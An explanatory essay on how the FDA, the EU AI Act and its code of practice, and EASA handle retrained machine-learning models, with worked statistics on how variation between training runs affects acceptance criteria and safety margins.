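In the United States, a company that retrains the model in a medical device generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a company can instead have planned changes authorized in advance.

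In that earlier version, the FDA describes a plan with three parts. The company first lists the changes it intends to make and how the updated device should perform. It then sets out how it will retrain and test the model, including the results that count as a pass. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Because the company commits to acceptance criteria before retraining, it can't choose a margin to fit the results.

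Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can release a retrained model without a new application if it follows the plan. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a change that can't meet the plan's acceptance criteria needs a new submission. The FDA lists failed retraining and missed performance criteria as examples of deviations from a plan, and selling a device that deviates can lead to seizure or an injunction. But a company never has to make a planned change, so it can discard a failed model and keep the old one in use.

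The plan covers models that don't exist yet, as a certificate for a training recipe would. It is a weaker guarantee, because each new model still has to pass its tests and nobody vouches for what share will pass. Variation between training runs determines how often retrained models fail. Suppose the invented recipe produced a medical chatbot and the plan used the acceptance limit of 3.04%. With the spread assumed earlier, about one retrained model in eight would fail. A company that retrained every quarter should expect roughly one failure every two years.

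The rules also keep a series of small, individually acceptable declines from lowering the standard for new devices without the FDA's review. Many devices reach the US market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the FDA compares the new device with the version of the existing one that it originally cleared, before any changes under the plan. A retrained version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

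The FDA also recommends that manufacturers tell users in the labeling that the device has a change plan and that updates may alter its performance. With that notice, a hospital that has adapted its work to one model would know to check the next one.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Under a July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), Article 15 will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

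The Act gives no figure for an "appropriate" level, so the provider has to choose one. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *What Article 15 actually asks for* explains that the provider must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The European Commission has to work with metrology authorities and others to encourage the development of benchmarks, which could eventually make these declarations comparable.

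The consistency requirement compares a system with itself over time. If the provider replaces the model during the system's life, the comparison also includes differences between training runs. A provider that expects to retrain would therefore be wise to declare a level that most future runs can meet, not the level its best run reached.

Whether retraining requires a new assessment under the EU AI Act depends on whether it counts as a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines this rule. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a change is substantial if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan it in the original assessment, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance are not substantial.

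Retraining with a new seed changes a model's weights but not its purpose. If the provider did not plan for it, the outcome depends on whether the new model still complies, which the provider can't know without testing it. A provider that planned for retraining and wrote its acceptance limits into the original assessment would be in much the same position as a company with an FDA change plan. The main difference is that the FDA reviews every change plan, while for most of the listed uses in the 2024 Act the provider carries out the assessment itself.

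### The code of practice for the most advanced models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers can comply with these rules by following the European Commission's voluntary code of practice. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models that pose "systemic risk", for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

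Companies that sign the code agree to define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on a model's capabilities, and to decide whether each risk is acceptable. They must include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment and for safeguards that may fail. The code does not specify the size of this margin, so each company chooses its own and justifies it in a report to the EU's AI Office.

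In a numerical assessment, the margin can work like a guard band. But companies may also express a risk in words, such as "moderate", which makes it unclear what a margin would be or how anyone could check it. Variation between runs would belong in the margin if the company wanted its decision to also cover future versions of the model.

A company has fewer requirements to meet for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's scores on tests of general and dangerous capabilities must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, although the company can disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in capabilities, behavior or safeguards that could foreseeably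 raise the risk materially.

The result of the test on capabilities depends largely on the allowance for error. Suppose two models come from the same recipe, and the new one is equally likely to score above or below the reference on each of ten independent benchmarks. The chance that it scores no higher than the reference on any of them is 1 in 1,024. To judge which increases are negligible, the company needs to know how much scores on each benchmark vary between runs. The difference between two of Madaan and colleagues' pretraining runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.0 on another, so a two-point increase would be very unusual on the first but common on the second.

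The condition about known differences has a weakness, because a company that hasn't compared the two models' refusals won't know of any. But Chang and colleagues' results make it foreseeable that a new pretraining run will produce some new failures, and filters tuned to the old ones may miss them. The code partly addresses the problem by requiring a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information about the reference model.

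A company with a similarly safe model doesn't have to get it tested by independent evaluators before release, give them free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. These checks might have revealed new failures. However, the reference model must have been through the full assessment or been on the market before the code appeared, which limits the drift that a long chain of comparisons could cause.

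The code also requires a company to update its report after a model's release if a change, such as further post-training, materially undermines its earlier reasons for calling the risk acceptable. If the company made the change deliberately and plans to release the changed model, it must complete the full assessment first. The report must also describe how versions planned for the next six months may differ in capabilities and behavior. A general description is enough, but data from repeated runs would make the forecast more informative.

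None of the chapter's measures requires a company to train a model again. The chapter requires reproducibility, but defines it as getting consistent results when someone repeats an evaluation.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for machine learning systems that assist or collaborate with people such as pilots and air traffic controllers. It covers only models that stay fixed once in use. Several of its objectives concern the training process as well as the finished model.

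Applicants must provide an analysis of the stability of their learning algorithm. EASA's main concern is the effect of small changes in the training data, such as replaced examples or labeling errors, but applicants may also consider other sources of instability, including the random initial weights. A separate objective covers the stability of the trained model, meaning how little its output changes when its input is slightly disturbed, for example by sensor noise. A model can be stable in this second sense even if another training run would have produced a quite different model.

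For supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, applicants must also provide evidence that the training process is reproducible. EASA connects this with choosing a model that is not too complex, because complex models can change a lot when the training data change. It suggests k-fold sampling as one way to measure this sensitivity. With ten folds, an applicant trains ten models, each on a different nine tenths of the data, and compares their errors. This is a form of repeated training, but it mixes the effect of different data with the effect of chance.

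EASA lets applicants set the acceptable levels of variance and stability but requires them to document their choices. The levels generally depend on how the system will be used.

Another objective could in principle make repeated runs unnecessary. Applicants should provide a generalization bound, a mathematical limit on the gap between a model's error in training and its error on new data. One bound that EASA gives as an example is

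gap < √( [ d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ) ] / n ),

where n is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the family of models, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. It applies to every model in the family at once, so it holds whichever seed produced the model. Unfortunately, it is far too loose for large networks. With a complexity of one million and ten million examples, it allows a gap of about 55 percentage points. Reducing that to one point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks and points to alternatives that rely on a large test set.

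Applicants must repeat the stability analysis if they move a system to another airport, give it a new function or update the software used to train it, but not if they only transfer the finished model to new onboard hardware. This distinction makes sense because new training software can produce a different model even from the same seed.

Applicants who use another company's model can rely on the model's documentation for the stability analysis, but if the documentation is insufficient, the objective applies to the applicants. An airline supplier could hardly repeat the pretraining of a large language model, so if such models enter aviation, their developers may come under commercial pressure to measure and publish how much their training runs vary.

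The objectives are guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. In response to the AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviacionaldia, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general framework to each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency was still moving toward such requirements in September 2026.

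### The case for testing only the finished model

Some engineers think certification needs much less information about training. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) describe a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a developer of autonomous cargo aircraft. The three argue that an applicant needs traceable records of only the model itself and the data used to certify it. They consider records of seeds, initial weights and training logs good practice, but write that these "might not be as critical" for certification.

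Their reason is that the same training data could produce many different models, and the regulator can test the one that will fly, much as it tests hardware. The same argument supports testing a single deployed checkpoint rather than certifying its training recipe. Xwing still made its own training exactly repeatable, which helps engineers investigate faults.

The argument is strongest for a component like the runway detector. Other systems check its output, for example against satellite positioning. The conditions it will meet, such as weather, distance and angle of approach, are also fairly well known. A chatbot receives a much wider range of inputs, including some from people looking for its weaknesses.

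Even for the runway detector, testing the finished model is difficult. The safety analysis in the example allows one failure in 10,000 approaches, but the certification data consist of 3,488 images from only nine flights. If every image were an independent trial and the detector never failed, the rule of three would show only that its failure rate is below about 0.09%, nearly nine times the permitted rate. Durand and colleagues therefore estimate the failure rate in simulation, using an algorithm that searches efficiently for the conditions under which the detector starts to fail.

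They stopped one search early to show what an applicant could do after a bad result. The estimated failure rate was 0.58%, far above the limit. One remedy would be to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performs better. They also recommend telling developers the general features of the failures but withholding the failed cases, so that developers don't simply train the model to pass the test.

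Durand and colleagues acknowledge that EASA considers an estimated failure rate necessary but not sufficient. The disagreement is largely about how much a test can establish, since evidence about training matters most when the test may miss a defect or the permitted failure rate is too low to verify by testing.

The approaches differ in what they approve and how they treat a retrained model:

| Approach | What is approved or justified | Limit or margin | Who sets it | After a change or retraining |
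|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Planned changes | Acceptance criteria fixed in advance | Manufacturer, with FDA authorization | No new application if the model meets the plan |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system | "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness | Provider | New assessment if the change is substantial |
| European Commission code of practice | The model, including its released versions | "Appropriate" safety margin | Developer, which justifies it to the AI Office | New assessment if the change undermines the earlier justification |
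| EASA guidance | The model and its training process | Acceptable variance and stability | Applicant | New stability analysis if the use or training software changes |
| Durand and colleagues | The finished model | Failure rate based on a hazard analysis | Applicant | New tests of the finished model |

### Snapshots are not separate runs

Companies that sign the European code also agree to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, including during training. They choose the points for these evaluations in advance, such as a stage of development or an amount of computing used. In practice this means testing snapshots from a training run, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

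Snapshots show when a behavior appeared and whether it is still changing. If a model's harmful-compliance rate rises and falls over the last few snapshots, the result depends on when training stops. But snapshots from one run share the same initial weights and much of the same training history, so any number of them counts as only one run. With one run, the distribution-free bound lets the developer be 95% confident only that at least 5% of future runs will do no worse than the worst run tested, compared with 74% after ten separate runs.

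Ten snapshots from one run and ten separate runs both produce ten scores, so they are easy to confuse in a published report. A clear report would identify the pretraining run, the post-training run and the training step behind each score. It would also give separate figures for the uncertainty of each score, the spread among snapshots and the spread between runs.

The code lists large samples, tests of statistical significance and repeated evaluations among the ways to show that a result is sound. These methods help measure the behavior of one checkpoint, but not how much behavior varies between training runs.

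Companies must also give the AI Office their relevant test results, an explanation of how they scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Five are enough to show what kind of test it was, but they don't show much about rare failures. If a model answers 2% of harmful requests, five random samples have only about a 10% chance of including a harmful answer.

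In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has published a list of unsolved problems in AI measurement. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman ask how evaluators should identify, quantify and communicate sources of uncertainty in an evaluation, and how to distinguish a system's worst-case performance from its average reliability. They also ask how well pre-release tests predict behavior after release, and how testing several models for comparison should differ from testing one. NIST's statistical work on benchmark accuracy partly answers the question about uncertainty.

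None of the questions mentions variation between training runs, although CAISI describes the list as an initial selection. Several would have different answers if evaluators considered this variation. For example, a model's worst-case performance could mean its response to the hardest prompt, or the performance of the worst model that the same training recipe might produce. CAISI has invited comments on the list, so developers and researchers could propose asking how many training runs are needed to support a claim about a training method.
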